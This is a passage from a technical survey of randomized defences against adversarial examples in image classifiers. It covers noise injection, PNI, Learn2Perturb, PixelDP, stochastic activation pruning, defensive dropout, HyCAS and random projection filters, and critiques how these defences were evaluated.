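A version of the argument does hold for networks built from convolutions and ReLUs. As long as the noise switches no ReLU on or off, the logits of such a network are linear in the noise. Take two classes, and let $m$ be the true label's lead in logits and $g$ the gradient of that lead with respect to the noise. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and the extra term becomes

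$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\|g\|^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the true label. This is convex and does penalise steepness. However, the factor $p(1-p)$ almost disappears when the network is confident. If $m=2$ and $\|g\|=1$, then $p(1-p)\|g\|^2$ is 0.105. Multiplying all the logits by 10 changes no label, yet reduces it to about 0.0000002. A network could therefore avoid the penalty by becoming more confident, without becoming any more robust.

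The noise in RSE is too large for this shortcut to work. At a standard deviation of 0.2, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical $\ell_2$ length of 11, since the image contains 3,072 numbers. The C&W attack needed an average distortion of 0.21 to fool the undefended VGG-16 more than 99% of the time. If the noise changes the lead in the example with a standard deviation of 2, the network mislabels the image in 16% of draws, and multiplying the logits by 10 greatly increases the loss on each of those mistakes. To lower the loss, the network has to increase the lead relative to the noise. The expansion does not capture this because it describes only what happens near zero noise. It also leaves out the upward shift that noise causes at a ReLU.

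All these derivatives are with respect to the noise, but an attacker changes the image. Derivatives with respect to the noise and the image are the same when the noise is added before the first convolution, because it is added directly to the pixels. Noise added deeper in the network affects only the layers after it. The layers before it can also make it negligible by scaling up their outputs. For example, if they multiply their outputs by 10 and the next layer divides by 10, noise of a fixed size has a tenth of its former effect. The network can't do this to noise in the input, because images have a fixed range. This may be why *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* found that noise in the internal layers alone was not enough for high robustness.

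### Why learned noise shrinks

Liu and colleagues chose their noise levels by hand. Because a network has many layers, which may need different amounts of noise, it would be convenient to learn the levels along with the weights, but ordinary training gets rid of the noise.

Khan, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Determinism in Neural Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, give a short proof for linear regression. With a single input $x$, a target $y$, and a random weight $w$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, the expected squared error is

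$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-wx)^2\big]=(y-\mu x)^2+s^2x^2.$$

The variance only adds to the error, so minimising the error reduces the variance to zero. More training data would not prevent this. The same happens in a deep network wherever the curvature in the expansion above is positive.

Khan and colleagues therefore imposed a minimum and a maximum variance on every weight and raised both during training whenever accuracy levelled off. On MNIST, their small network had a clean accuracy of 97.87%. Under DeepFool, an attack that moves an image step by step until its label changes, its accuracy was 78.42%, compared with 40.15% without the limits. The limits clearly kept the noise from vanishing, but DeepFool, like FAB, stops close to the decision boundary, so it is a poor test of a random network.

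### Parametric Noise Injection

Rakin and colleagues kept the noise from vanishing by combining it with adversarial training. Parametric Noise Injection (PNI) replaces each value $v_i$ in a layer with

$$\tilde v_i=v_i+\alpha\,\eta_i,\qquad \eta_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_v^2),$$

where $\sigma_v$ is the standard deviation of all the values in that layer. The values can be features, weights or pixels. Because the noise grows with them, a layer cannot escape it by enlarging its outputs. The coefficient $\alpha$ starts at 0.25, and training adjusts it by gradient descent, normally with one coefficient per layer. Rakin and colleagues exempted $\alpha$ from weight decay, the usual penalty on large parameters, which would have pushed it towards zero as well.

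They trained a 20-layer residual network (ResNet-20) on CIFAR-10 in three ways, with noise on the weights:

- Ordinary training drove every coefficient below 0.01. The network had 92.11% clean accuracy and 0% under PGD.
- Adversarial training with the noise switched off while generating the attacks left almost all the coefficients near zero, but one grew to 5.856. Clean accuracy was 71.00%, and accuracy under PGD was 18.11%.
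- Adversarial training with the noise on throughout gave coefficients between 0.049 and 0.771 in the first five layers, and at most 0.033 in the other fifteen. Clean accuracy was 84.89%, and accuracy under PGD was 45.94%.

Adversarial training without any noise gave 83.84% and 39.14%. All these attacks used seven steps and a limit of 8/255.

In the third version, half of the training loss comes from clean images and half from attacked ones. Noise raises the clean half but lowers the attacked half if it makes the attacks less effective, and $\alpha$ settles where these two effects balance. However, the loss doesn't distinguish between noise that reduces the damage by making the network's decisions more stable and noise that does so merely by giving the seven-step attack unreliable gradients.

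When the noise was switched off in a trained network, clean accuracy rose slightly to 85.48%, so the mismatch between training and use did no harm there. Accuracy under PGD fell to 31.45%, lower than for a network that had never had noise. Larger networks appeared to depend less on the noise, and a 56-layer version with it off still did slightly better than plain adversarial training (41.6% against 40.1%).

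Rakin and colleagues found that adding noise to a network's features protected it less than adding noise to its weights. With noise on the layer outputs, accuracy under PGD was 43.83%, hardly more than the 43.25% with noise on the input image alone. They also tried an attack that estimates gradients from the model's scores, using 200 images and a larger network. It succeeded close to 80% of the time against plain adversarial training, 69.61% against feature noise and 57.72% against weight noise.

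Rakin and colleagues argue that PNI's protection does not come from unreliable gradients. PNI passed a five-point checklist of warning signs, such as one-step attacks doing better than many-step ones, and its advantage over adversarial training held under 100 steps of PGD. Both checks are reasonable, but neither tests an attack that averages the gradient over the noise at each step. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) re-examines PNI and, as its title indicates, rejects the checklist as proof.

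### Learn2Perturb

Most of PNI's coefficients ended up close to zero even with adversarial training. Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Learn2Perturb*, put this down to the loss, which still favours removing the noise, and added a term that rewards keeping it. Their method adds Gaussian noise after every convolution, with a separate standard deviation $\theta$ for each element of each feature map, and minimises

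$$L-\frac{\gamma}{\tau}\sum\sqrt{\theta}.$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets the strength of the reward, and $\tau$ grows slowly during training so that the noise levels can settle. The reward pushes $\theta$ upwards in proportion to $1/\sqrt\theta$, so the push is ten times as strong at $\theta = 0.01$ as at $\theta = 1$. A fixed minimum also stops $\theta$ from reaching zero.

Training begins with 20 epochs (passes through the training data) without noise, then alternates between updating the weights and updating the noise levels, keeping the other fixed each time. The method also includes adversarial training, as PNI does.

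Jeddi and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network. The last column gives results for a PGD attack that averages its gradient over 80 draws at each step, probably on the same network.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | PGD, 7 steps | PGD averaged over 80 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.46% | 43.9% | – |
| PNI (noise on weights) | 87.21% | 49.42% | 48.65% |
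| Learn2Perturb | 85.30% | 56.06% | 53.34% |

Averaging lowered Learn2Perturb's accuracy by about three points and PNI's by less than one, so most of the advantage over adversarial training remained under this attack. The comparisons for other network sizes are less trustworthy. Six PGD results, for two defences at three network depths, are all 54.62% ± 0.06, and another table in the same paper gives 54.84% for one of them. The repeated value looks like a copying error.

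In one variant, Jeddi and colleagues set the noise levels using only the reward, ignoring the classification loss. The network still kept 53.33% accuracy under PGD, but its clean accuracy fell to 82.46%. Most of the robustness therefore came from having enough noise, and learning from the loss mainly helped place the noise where it reduced clean accuracy less.

They also measured how the C&W attack's strength depends on $\kappa$, the margin by which it tries to make a wrong label outscore the true one. With $\kappa=0$, Learn2Perturb kept 83.6% accuracy and PNI 66.9%. With $\kappa=5$, they kept 34.8% and 0.8%. An attack that stops at the decision boundary therefore makes a random network look much stronger than it is. RSE's high scores come from the same kind of attack, so they should be read with the same caution, even though Liu and colleagues adapted their attack to the randomness.

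The robustness levels in all these results are now out of date. They were measured with short PGD attacks, whereas the best adversarially trained networks now keep about 75% accuracy under AutoAttack, a harder test. The gain from noise over the same network without it is still interesting.

### Weight-covariance alignment

Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2020), in *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, dropped adversarial training and derived their reward for noise from a theorem. They add noise in one place, the feature vector just before the final linear layer. For two classes, the output is

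$$h(x)=w^{\top}\big(f(x)+z\big)+b,\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma),$$

where $f(x)$ is the feature vector, $w$ and $b$ are the weights and bias of the final layer, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the noise, which describes how strong the noise is in each direction. The sign of $h(x)$ is the decision.

The final layer turns the noise into a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $s=\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}$. If the noise-free output is on the correct side by a margin $m$, the classifier makes a mistake with probability $\Phi(-m/s)$. Suppose no permitted attack can change the noise-free output by more than $D$. The probability of a mistake then rises to at most $\Phi((D-m)/s)$. Since $\Phi$ is nowhere steeper than $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, the increase is at most

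$$\frac{D}{\sqrt{2\pi\,w^{\top}\Sigma w}}.$$

More noise along $w$ makes this bound smaller. The training loss therefore subtracts $\ln(w_i^\top\Sigma w_i)$ for each class $i$, a penalty that grows without limit as the noise approaches zero. A second penalty, on the size of the weights and the covariance, prevents the network from lowering the loss just by making them larger.

The earlier methods draw noise independently for each feature, but Eustratiadis and colleagues let it be correlated. With two features and weights $w=(1,1)$, independent noise of variance 1 on each feature gives $w^\top\Sigma w=2$. If both features receive the same noise value, the result is 4, although the variance on each feature is still 1. Correlated noise can be aligned with whatever weights suit the classification. The covariance matrix stays small (32 × 32 for ten classes) because an extra layer first shortens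 the feature vector.

The theorem limits how much accuracy falls under attack, but it doesn't guarantee high accuracy under attack. If the margin is 2 and an attack reduces it by 1, the error rate rises from 2.3% to 15.9% with $s=1$, and from 30.9% to 40.1% with $s=4$. The larger noise narrows the gap but makes the classifier less accurate both with and without the attack. Noise improves accuracy under attack only when the attack would otherwise cross the decision boundary. An attack that reduces the same margin by 3 always fools the noise-free classifier, but it fools the one with $s=4$ only 59.9% of the time. For the method to work well, training has to widen the margins as it adds noise, without also increasing $D$, and the loss doesn't limit $D$ directly.

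The bound also applies to a single noisy output. The noise here passes only through a linear layer, so averaging the outputs over many draws recovers the noise-free network. Averaging would therefore remove this defence's randomness, whereas it improves RSE's accuracy.

Eustratiadis and colleagues report better robustness than the earlier random defences on CIFAR-10 and three other image collections. They averaged the attacker's gradients over 50 draws, after finding that more draws made no difference. Their figures for PNI and Learn2Perturb come from Jeddi and colleagues, who used a PGD attack with different settings, so the results are not directly comparable.

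### A guarantee from noise after the first layer

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) obtained a stronger result with a defence called PixelDP. It guarantees, for individual images, that no attack within a stated limit can change the network's answer.

The idea comes from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics about a database without revealing any one person's record. It adds enough noise that changing one record barely changes the probability of any result. Lecuyer and colleagues treat the image as the database and its pixels as the records. A random function $A$ has the property they need if, for any two images $x$ and $x'$ within the attack limit and any set $S$ of outputs,

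$$P\big(A(x)\in S\big)\le q\,P\big(A(x')\in S\big)+t.$$

The factor $q$ is slightly above 1 and the allowance $t$ is close to 0. (Privacy researchers write them as $e^{\varepsilon}$ and $\delta$.)

The network gets this property from one noise layer, which can act on the image itself or come after the first layer. The defender has to know the sensitivity of everything before the noise, which is the most its output can change for a given change in the image. An ordinary first layer may be very sensitive, so PixelDP constrains that layer's weights during training to keep the sensitivity at a fixed value. The standard deviation of the noise is then proportional to this sensitivity and to the attack limit. The network therefore can't make the noise negligible by enlarging the features, because larger features would raise the sensitivity and so add more noise.

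The layers after the noise need no analysis, because no computation on the noisy features can make two nearly indistinguishable distributions easier to tell apart. Privacy researchers call this the post-processing property. It requires that everything pass through the noise, so a shortcut connection that carries clean features around the noise layer would break the guarantee.

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the inequality carries over to their averages. Let $a_k$ be the average score of the leading label over all draws and $a_i$ that of the runner-up. Under attack, the leader keeps at least $(a_k-t)/q$ and the runner-up gets at most $q\,a_i+t$. The leader stays ahead if

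$$a_k>q^2a_i+(1+q)\,t.$$

With $q=1.5$, $t=0.01$ and a runner-up at 0.2, the leader needs a score above 0.475. A score of 0.5 is enough because it can fall only to 0.327, while the runner-up can rise only to 0.31. The network can't compute the exact averages, so it estimates them from repeated runs and allows for sampling error. The guarantee therefore holds with a chosen high probability.

The inequality holds even if the later layers were not trained with the noise, but it would then be of little use. Those layers would often give the labels nearly equal average scores, which fail the condition, or favour a wrong label, to which the guarantee would then apply. Lecuyer and colleagues train the whole network on its usual loss with the noise in place, so that the right label's average score exceeds the others by enough to meet the condition.

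PixelDP was the first defence with a robustness guarantee that worked on a network as large as Inception on ImageNet, but its guarantees cover only small changes to the image. Rakin and colleagues list a PixelDP network built for a limit of 0.1 at 87% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and only 25% under PGD. This does not contradict the guarantee. If the 0.1 is an $\ell_2$ distance, an attack that changes every value by 8/255 moves the image about 17 times that far. Randomised smoothing later developed from this work.

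### Hardware faults as training noise

In 2026, Omidi and colleagues used hardware errors as the noise, and only during training. They lowered the supply voltage of an NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics processor until it was just short of crashing. At that voltage some transistors switch too late, so the processor occasionally gets a calculation slightly wrong. The trained network runs at normal voltage, so it gives the same answer every time it sees the same input, and an attacker has no randomness to average over.

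The researchers first multiplied two sets of numbers a billion times at low voltage and compared the results with those at normal voltage. Nearly all the errors were in the mantissa, mostly in its less significant digits. The mantissa is the part of a stored number that holds its digits rather than its overall size. Running a trained network at low voltage hardly changed its accuracy.

Next they trained three networks (LeNet, VGG-6 and MobileNetV3) on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ordinary and with adversarial training, at both voltages. Each pair of runs used the same starting weights and random seeds. Against 100-step PGD, the low-voltage networks were more accurate at every attack limit where either network classified any images correctly. The gain was smaller for MobileNetV3, the deepest of the three, perhaps because its many layers absorb small errors. Lowering the voltage also cut power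 use by 34% to 39%.

These networks are deterministic in use, so random gradients cannot explain their gain, though they might explain PNI's. It is still hard to see how such tiny errors could make a network noticeably smoother, because in the expansion for RSE the effect of noise is proportional to its variance, which would be minute here. Omidi and colleagues suggest that the errors add up over millions of training steps because they affect every calculation, including the weight updates, which RSE's noise affects only indirectly.

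The gain in robustness may also be due to chance. Two training runs that differ by a single rounding error can end with quite different weights, and some networks happen to turn out more robust than others. Matching the seeds does not prevent this, because the runs diverge at the first fault. The gain is consistent across all the networks and both kinds of training, which makes pure chance less likely, but measuring how much of it the voltage causes would require many repeated pairs of runs. Omidi and colleagues call their results preliminary.

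## Features dropped or masked at random

A defender can delete some features instead of adding noise to them. The idea comes from dropout, a training technique that sets each unit in a layer (each number the layer computes) to zero with a fixed probability at each training step. Since any unit may be missing, the network learns not to rely on particular combinations of units, which usually makes it more accurate on new data. Ordinary dropout stops when training ends, but several defences keep deleting units at random afterwards, when the network is in use, so that the attacker cannot know which ones will be missing.

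### Stochastic Activation Pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, wanted a defence that needs no retraining. They started from game theory: in a contest where one side gains what the other loses, the best strategy generally involves choosing at random. Stochastic Activation Pruning (SAP) acts after every ReLU layer of an existing network. For a layer whose units have the values $h_1,\dots,h_a$, it has four steps:

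1. Give each unit $j$ a probability proportional to its size, $p_j=|h_j|/\sum_k|h_k|$.
2. Draw $r$ samples from the units with these probabilities. The same unit can come up more than once.
3. Keep every unit that came up at least once, and set the others to zero.
4. Divide each surviving value by the chance that the unit had of surviving, $q_j=1-(1-p_j)^r$.

Suppose a layer has ten units whose values add up to 20, and one of them has the value 2. Each sample picks that unit with probability 0.1, so ten samples all miss it with probability $0.9^{10}=0.35$, and it is kept with probability 0.65. If the unit is kept, SAP multiplies its value by $1/0.65=1.54$, which gives 3.07. Otherwise, SAP sets the value to 0.

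Units with large activations nearly always survive. Dhillon and colleagues recommend drawing as many samples as the layer has units. In a wide layer, a unit with an average activation then survives 63% of the time, one three times as large 95% of the time, and one a tenth as large 10% of the time. Units that the ReLU has set to zero stay at zero. If half the units are at zero, a typical active unit is twice the layer's average and survives 86% of the time.

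### Why the average is right for only one layer

The unit in the example averages $0.65\times3.07+0.35\times0=2$, its original value. The next layer multiplies each unit by a weight $w_j$ and adds up the results, so its input is also right on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j w_j\hat h_j\Big]=\sum_j w_j\,q_j\,\frac{h_j}{q_j}=\sum_j w_jh_j.$$

Here $\hat h_j$ is the unit's value after pruning. The equation holds for any weights, including those of a network trained without pruning, which is the argument for using SAP without retraining. Without the rescaling, the unit would average only 1.3.

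A single run can still be far from the average. The standard deviation of a pruned unit is $h_j\sqrt{(1-q_j)/q_j}$, or 1.46 for the unit with value 2. SAP limits this spread for units with large values, where it would do the most harm. In a wide layer with an average value of 2, a unit with value 6 has a standard deviation of 1.4. Dropout that kept 63% of all units regardless of value, and rescaled them in the same way, would give that unit a standard deviation of 4.6. Dhillon and colleagues therefore argue that SAP, unlike dropout, suits pretrained networks.

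The next ReLU turns some of this spread into a systematic error. Suppose two units in the ten-unit layer both have the value 2, and a unit in the next layer adds one and subtracts the other. Without pruning, that unit's input and output are both 0. With SAP, only the added unit survives in 24% of draws, which gives 3.07. Only the subtracted unit survives in another 24%, which gives −3.07, and the ReLU changes this to 0. The average output is therefore 0.74 instead of 0. As with Gaussian noise, averaging over repeated runs does not remove this shift. SAP then prunes the next layer with probabilities computed from the shifted values, so the errors can build up. Dhillon and colleagues acknowledge that the argument about averages is exact only for a linear network, and otherwise rely on experiments.

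### What SAP costs

Dhillon and colleagues' 20-layer residual network had a clean accuracy of 89.8% on CIFAR-10. SAP lowered this to 83.3% when they drew as many samples as there were units in each layer and averaged the output over repeated runs. They found that drawing fewer samples lowered clean accuracy further, while drawing many returned the network to its original behaviour, including its weakness against attacks.

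*Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) reports that a version that ran the network only once per image, with no averaging, needed twice as many samples to reach about 83%. Doubling the samples raises an average unit's chance of being kept from 63% to 86%.

SAP's effect on performance without an attack varied widely across other networks. It reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy from 75.0% to 74.1%, perhaps because adversarial training had already made the network's later layers less sensitive to disturbances. In six Atari games, it reduced an unattacked network's score by 4.5% (Bowling) to 65.8% (BattleZone).

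Dhillon and colleagues originally tested SAP against a many-step gradient attack that could change each pixel by up to 4 on the 0-to-255 scale. The network with SAP kept 76.7% accuracy when the attacker computed gradients through SAP, averaging ten draws at each step, but only 50.8% when the attacker ignored SAP and used the original network. An attack on the real target should do at least as well as an attack on a substitute, so the higher figure is partly due to a weak attack. Dhillon and Carlini later reduced SAP's accuracy to 0.1% with an attack that leaves the pruning out of its gradient calculation.

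Dhillon and colleagues also tried adding Gaussian noise to the weights or activations of the same pretrained network, scaling them by random factors, and pruning weights. None of these methods protected the network, and the researchers did not explain why SAP seemed to work when the others failed. The later attack suggests that SAP did not protect the network either.

### Dropout in training and in use

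In *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018) train the network with dropout and leave it on after training. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) describes two ways this differs from SAP. Defensive dropout drops units with equal probability whatever the size of their activations, and it does so in training as well as in use, possibly at different rates.

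Wang and colleagues apply dropout to the first fully connected layer only, which has 200 units in their MNIST network and 256 in their CIFAR-10 network. They train with the dropout rate that gives the best clean accuracy. Then they fix the weights and raise the dropout rate used after training step by step, generating attacks and measuring accuracy at each step, until clean accuracy has fallen as far as the defender will accept. The network divides the values of the surviving units by the share of units it keeps. At a dropout rate of 0.7, for example, a unit with value 2 becomes 6.67 in 30% of runs and 0 in the others.

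For MNIST, they settled on a dropout rate of 0.3 in training and 0.5 at inference, which lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points from about 99.4%. For CIFAR-10 they used 0.7 in both, and accuracy fell from 80% to 77%. Training with missing units and limiting dropout to one layer help explain why the loss is small for such heavy deletion. Clean accuracy fell as the inference rate rose, but a suitable training rate recovered part of the loss.

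Without the defence, the C&W attack succeeded every time on both datasets. Defensive dropout reduced its success rate to 13.89% on MNIST and 43.33% on CIFAR-10. SAP on the same CIFAR-10 architecture, at a similar clean accuracy of 76.39%, reduced it only to 77.78%. These were targeted attacks, which count as successful only if the network gives one particular wrong label, so some of the failed attacks may still have caused a different wrong label. The CIFAR-10 sample seems to have been tiny, because every C&W success rate that Wang and colleagues report for that dataset is a multiple of 1/90, which would fit ten images with nine wrong labels each.

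Dhillon and colleagues, by contrast, had found no additional robustness in networks trained with dropout and used with it still on. They suspected that dropout training teaches a network to compute nearly the same function whichever units are missing, so an adversarial example made for one random choice of dropped units would also work for the others.

The two groups may disagree because they used different attacks. Dhillon and colleagues averaged the attacker's gradients over several draws. Wang and colleagues' attacker knew both dropout rates and computed gradients on sampled sub-networks, as dropout training does, but did not average many of them before each step. Wang and colleagues attribute their defence's success to the large variance of these gradients, which averaging reduces. In their CIFAR-10 tests with the one-step fast gradient sign method, training with dropout and then switching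 it off cut the attack's success rate from 32.48% to 15.87%, and leaving it on in use lowered the rate only a little further, to 13.89%.

### False signals and missing inputs

*Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Ge, Chau and colleagues, 2020) generalises dropout. During training, its method replaces the outputs of randomly chosen units in one or more hidden layers with random noise instead of zero. Zero is a common output after a ReLU and means only that the unit has detected nothing, whereas noise can look like a strong signal for something that is not in the image. The network therefore has to learn not to rely too much on any one unit, which it also needs to do when an attacker raises or lowers units' outputs.

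Randomness in training may also make it harder to attack one network by practising on another, because, as Ge and colleagues point out, two networks trained with dropout are likely to differ more than two trained without it. They tested this with a grey-box attacker who knows the architecture, the defence, the training method and the distribution of the training data, but not the final weights. This attacker trains many substitute networks, looks for adversarial examples that fool several of them at once, tests those examples on further substitutes that were held back, and uses only the ones that fool enough of these against the real target. These attacks transferred much more often than the usual ones, so earlier tests with a single substitute had probably overrated many defences. Random Spiking still improved resistance to both this attacker and a white-box one, especially in combination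 with adversarial training.

Qinglong Wang and colleagues proposed random feature nullification for malware detectors in 2016. It randomly deletes parts of the input itself, both in training and in use. A malware detector may work from a long list of yes-or-no facts about a program, such as which files it opens. An attacker disguises a malicious program by changing some of these facts, but the disguise fails if the detector ignores too many of the changed facts. Suppose the detector ignores 30% of the facts at random and the disguise depends on five particular changes. The disguise then works in only 17% of runs. However, if the attacker can make ten changes, any five of which would be enough, it works in 95% of runs.

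Deleting features at random lowers clean accuracy less when the features overlap. If several features reveal the same program behaviour, a detector trained with deletions can learn to use whichever remain, but if only one feature reveals it, deleting that feature loses the information. A defender can also use a secret key to choose the deleted features once, and train a classifier for that choice.

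### Random attention masks

Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, use random masks that amplify features by varying amounts instead of deleting them. Their method, HyCAS, replaces each convolution with three parallel streams. The first uses an ordinary learned convolution. The second removes high frequencies from the feature map, which can contain small perturbations, and mixes the channels before the convolution. The third uses random filters that the network redraws. The network then combines the three outputs into one feature map, using learned weights that add up to 1 for each channel.

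The masks act on the output of each stream, and once more on the combined map. If $H(x)$ is a stream's output before masking, the masked output is

$$G(x)=H(x)+M\odot H(x),$$

where $M$ holds a random number between 0 and 1 for each feature and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Each feature therefore ends up between one and two times its original size. If the mask values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of a feature would be 19% of its average, compared with about 75% for an average-sized unit under SAP.

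HyCAS also limits the network's Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which its output can change as its input changes. It estimates the most that each convolution's filter can amplify a change in its input, and divides the weights by that number if it exceeds 1. A change of length $\|\delta\|_2$ in the input then changes $H$ by at most $\|\delta\|_2$, and the mask can at most double this. If the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, no logit can move by more than $2\|\delta\|_2$. The gap $\Delta$ between the top two logits, averaged over the random draws, can then shrink by at most $4\|\delta\|_2$, so no perturbation shorter than $\Delta/4$ can change the decision. For a gap of 1.2, that length is 0.3.

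Keeping the bound at 2 for a whole network is difficult because each block can double the change, so ten blocks could multiply it by 1,024. Dhar and colleagues scale the network down to compensate, then divide the last layer by whatever factor is still needed. This restores the bound but also shrinks the gaps between the logits. If the last layer had to make up for all ten blocks, it would be divided by 512. A gap of 1.2 would become 0.0023, and the radius would be far too small to be useful.

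The proof also has gaps. It assumes that the masks do not depend on the features. This matches the main description of HyCAS, but in the detailed description HyCAS computes each mask from the current feature map and then adds noise, so an attacker could change a feature and its mask together. If the mask equalled the feature for values between 0 and 1, for example, the output would be $h+h^2$, whose slope is almost 3 when $h$ is close to 1, above the bound of 2. The proof for the combined output also omits the mask that HyCAS applies after combining the streams, which could double the change in the output again.

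### HyCAS's certified accuracy

Dhar and colleagues measure certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a guarantee out to a given radius. HyCAS computes one radius from the Lipschitz bound and another from randomised smoothing with Gaussian noise on the image, then reports the larger. With a noise standard deviation of 0.25, it reached 85.4% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0 (clean accuracy), 56.7% at radius 0.5 and 36.5% at radius 1. Adaptive randomised smoothing, the best earlier method in the comparison, reached 84.1%, 51.4% and 30.9%. The differences were smaller on ImageNet, where HyCAS reached 72.3%, 55.6% and 40.7% at the same radii, and adaptive smoothing reached 71.1%, 52.7% and 39.1%.

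The guarantees from smoothing do not depend on the disputed Lipschitz bound, but they have a maximum radius. Dhar and colleagues estimate each vote from 100,000 samples with a 0.1% chance of error. Even if every sample gives the same label, ordinary smoothing at this noise level can guarantee a radius of only 0.95. The figures of 36.5% at radius 1 and 8.5% at radius 2 must therefore rely on something else. HyCAS has an optional second form of smoothing that might account for some of the 36.5%, but the Lipschitz bound is the more likely source, in which case the guarantees at large radii hold only if the proof of that bound is correct.

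### Comparison with random filters and random weights

To test HyCAS against actual attacks, Dhar and colleagues combined it with adversarial training. They compared the combination with adversarial training alone and with two other random defences: Dong and Xu's random projection filters, and constrained random weights (CTRW), which draws weights at random within learned limits. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at the 8/255 limit, for four medical image datasets.

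| Defence | Chest X-rays | Bowel tissue | Skin lesions | Retinas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 89.1% / 74.2% | 92.2% / 76.3% | 75.2% / 54.2% | 78.2% / 58.3% |
| Random projection filters | 88.4% / 82.5% | 91.1% / 84.2% | 74.3% / 62.6% | 77.1% / 66.4% |
| Constrained random weights | 88.4% / 84.5% | 90.4% / 86.7% | 74.3% / 63.3% | 76.4% / 69.7% |
| HyCAS | 89.5% / 86.9% | 91.3% / 88.2% | 74.6% / 65.8% | 77.6% / 71.8% |

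HyCAS is at most 0.9 points less accurate than adversarial training on clean inputs, and 11.6 to 13.5 points more accurate under attack. Its lead over constrained random weights, 1.5 to 2.5 points, is much less certain, because each result comes from five training runs, with standard deviations of 2.4 to 3.5 points. All four leads favour HyCAS, but none is larger than about 1.6 standard errors.

Dhar and colleagues also seem to have made a copying error. They repeated the chest and bowel tests with ordinary PGD instead of the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack. Every other defence did better against ordinary PGD, as expected, but the HyCAS figures are identical in both tests, down to the standard deviations.

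A more serious doubt is that the attack may have been too weak. Dhar and colleagues draw the masks and random filters once per batch, hold them fixed while they generate the adversarial examples, and draw one fresh set for each test image. The attack therefore never averages its gradients over draws, which Croce and Hein recommend for random classifiers. On the chest X-rays, the self-adjusting PGD attack lowered the accuracy of HyCAS by only 0.9 points, from 89.5% to 88.6%, but lowered that of the adversarially trained network by 14.4 points. Such a small drop could mean either that HyCAS is exceptionally robust or that the attack was weak, and SAP also looked strong until it faced a better attack. Dhar and colleagues observe that attackers who average over the internal noise have often defeated random defences that lack guarantees. Such an attack on HyCAS would show how much of its lead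 over adversarial training is real.

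## Random filters and random weights

Rakin and colleagues added noise to learned filters, whereas Dong and Xu, in *Adversarial Robustness via Random Projection Filters* (2023), replaced some of the filters with random ones. Their defence, Random Projection Filters (RPF), draws new random filters every time the network runs.

### A layer with random filters

Suppose a layer has $N$ filters of side $r$. RPF draws every weight in the first $N_r$ filters from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/r^2$, and trains the remaining $N-N_r$ as usual. At position $(p,q)$ the layer outputs

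$$z(p,q)=\big[F_1*[x]_{p,q},\,\dots,\,F_{N_r}*[x]_{p,q},\;F_{N_r+1}*[x]_{p,q},\,\dots,\,F_N*[x]_{p,q}\big],$$

where $[x]_{p,q}$ is the patch of the input under the filter, and $*$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the products.

For most of their CIFAR-10 tests, Dong and Xu used ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network. They applied RPF only to the first layer, where they made 48 of the 64 filters random. Each filter covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, so it has 27 weights. Every run therefore uses 1,296 new random weights, while the 16 trained filters have 432 weights in total.

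The output of a random filter has no fixed meaning, since it may be large for a bright spot in one run and for a dark edge in the next. The 48 random outputs are combinations of the patch's 27 numbers, and they are almost always enough to recover those numbers if the filters are known. But the later layers have fixed weights and are not given the random filters. They can use only the properties of the outputs that stay roughly the same from draw to draw, plus the outputs of the 16 trained filters.

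### Why random filters keep distances

One such property is length. If a filter's weights have variance $s^2$, its output for a patch $v$ is a Gaussian number with mean 0 and variance $s^2\|v\|^2$. The average of the 48 squared outputs, divided by $s^2$, estimates $\|v\|^2$ with a typical error of $\sqrt{2/48}$, or 20%. Because convolution is linear, the differences between two patches' outputs estimate the squared distance between the patches in the same way, so any one draw roughly preserves how similar patches are to each other.

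The general result is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. For $m$ points and a tolerance $\epsilon$, a random projection to more than $8\ln(m)/\epsilon^2$ dimensions can keep every squared distance between the points within a factor of $1\pm\epsilon$. For 10,000 points and a tolerance of 0.5, about 295 dimensions are enough, regardless of the original number of dimensions.

A layer with RPF also contains trained filters, which the lemma does not cover, so Dong and Xu prove a version for mixed layers. It concerns inner products $\langle x,y\rangle$ (multiply matching entries and add), from which distances follow. Random filters preserve inner products on average if their variance is $1/r^2$. With 3 × 3 filters, for example, each pixel away from the edge falls under the filter nine times, and a variance of 1/9 cancels this out. Trained filters have no such property and can shift the result by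 up to some amount $D$. The theorem says that the layer's average inner product stays within $\epsilon$ of the original, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if there are enough random filters. In one of its two cases, the condition is

$$N_r>\frac{(D-\epsilon)N+K\log(2Cn^2/\delta)}{D}.$$

Here $n$ is the width of the input, $C$ is a constant, and $K$ grows with the size of the input patches and of the filters' weights. Without the $K$ term, a tolerance of $0.3D$ would require at least 70% of the filters to be random. The $K$ term raises this share, so Dong and Xu lower $K$ by shrinking the trained filters in that layer with extra weight decay.

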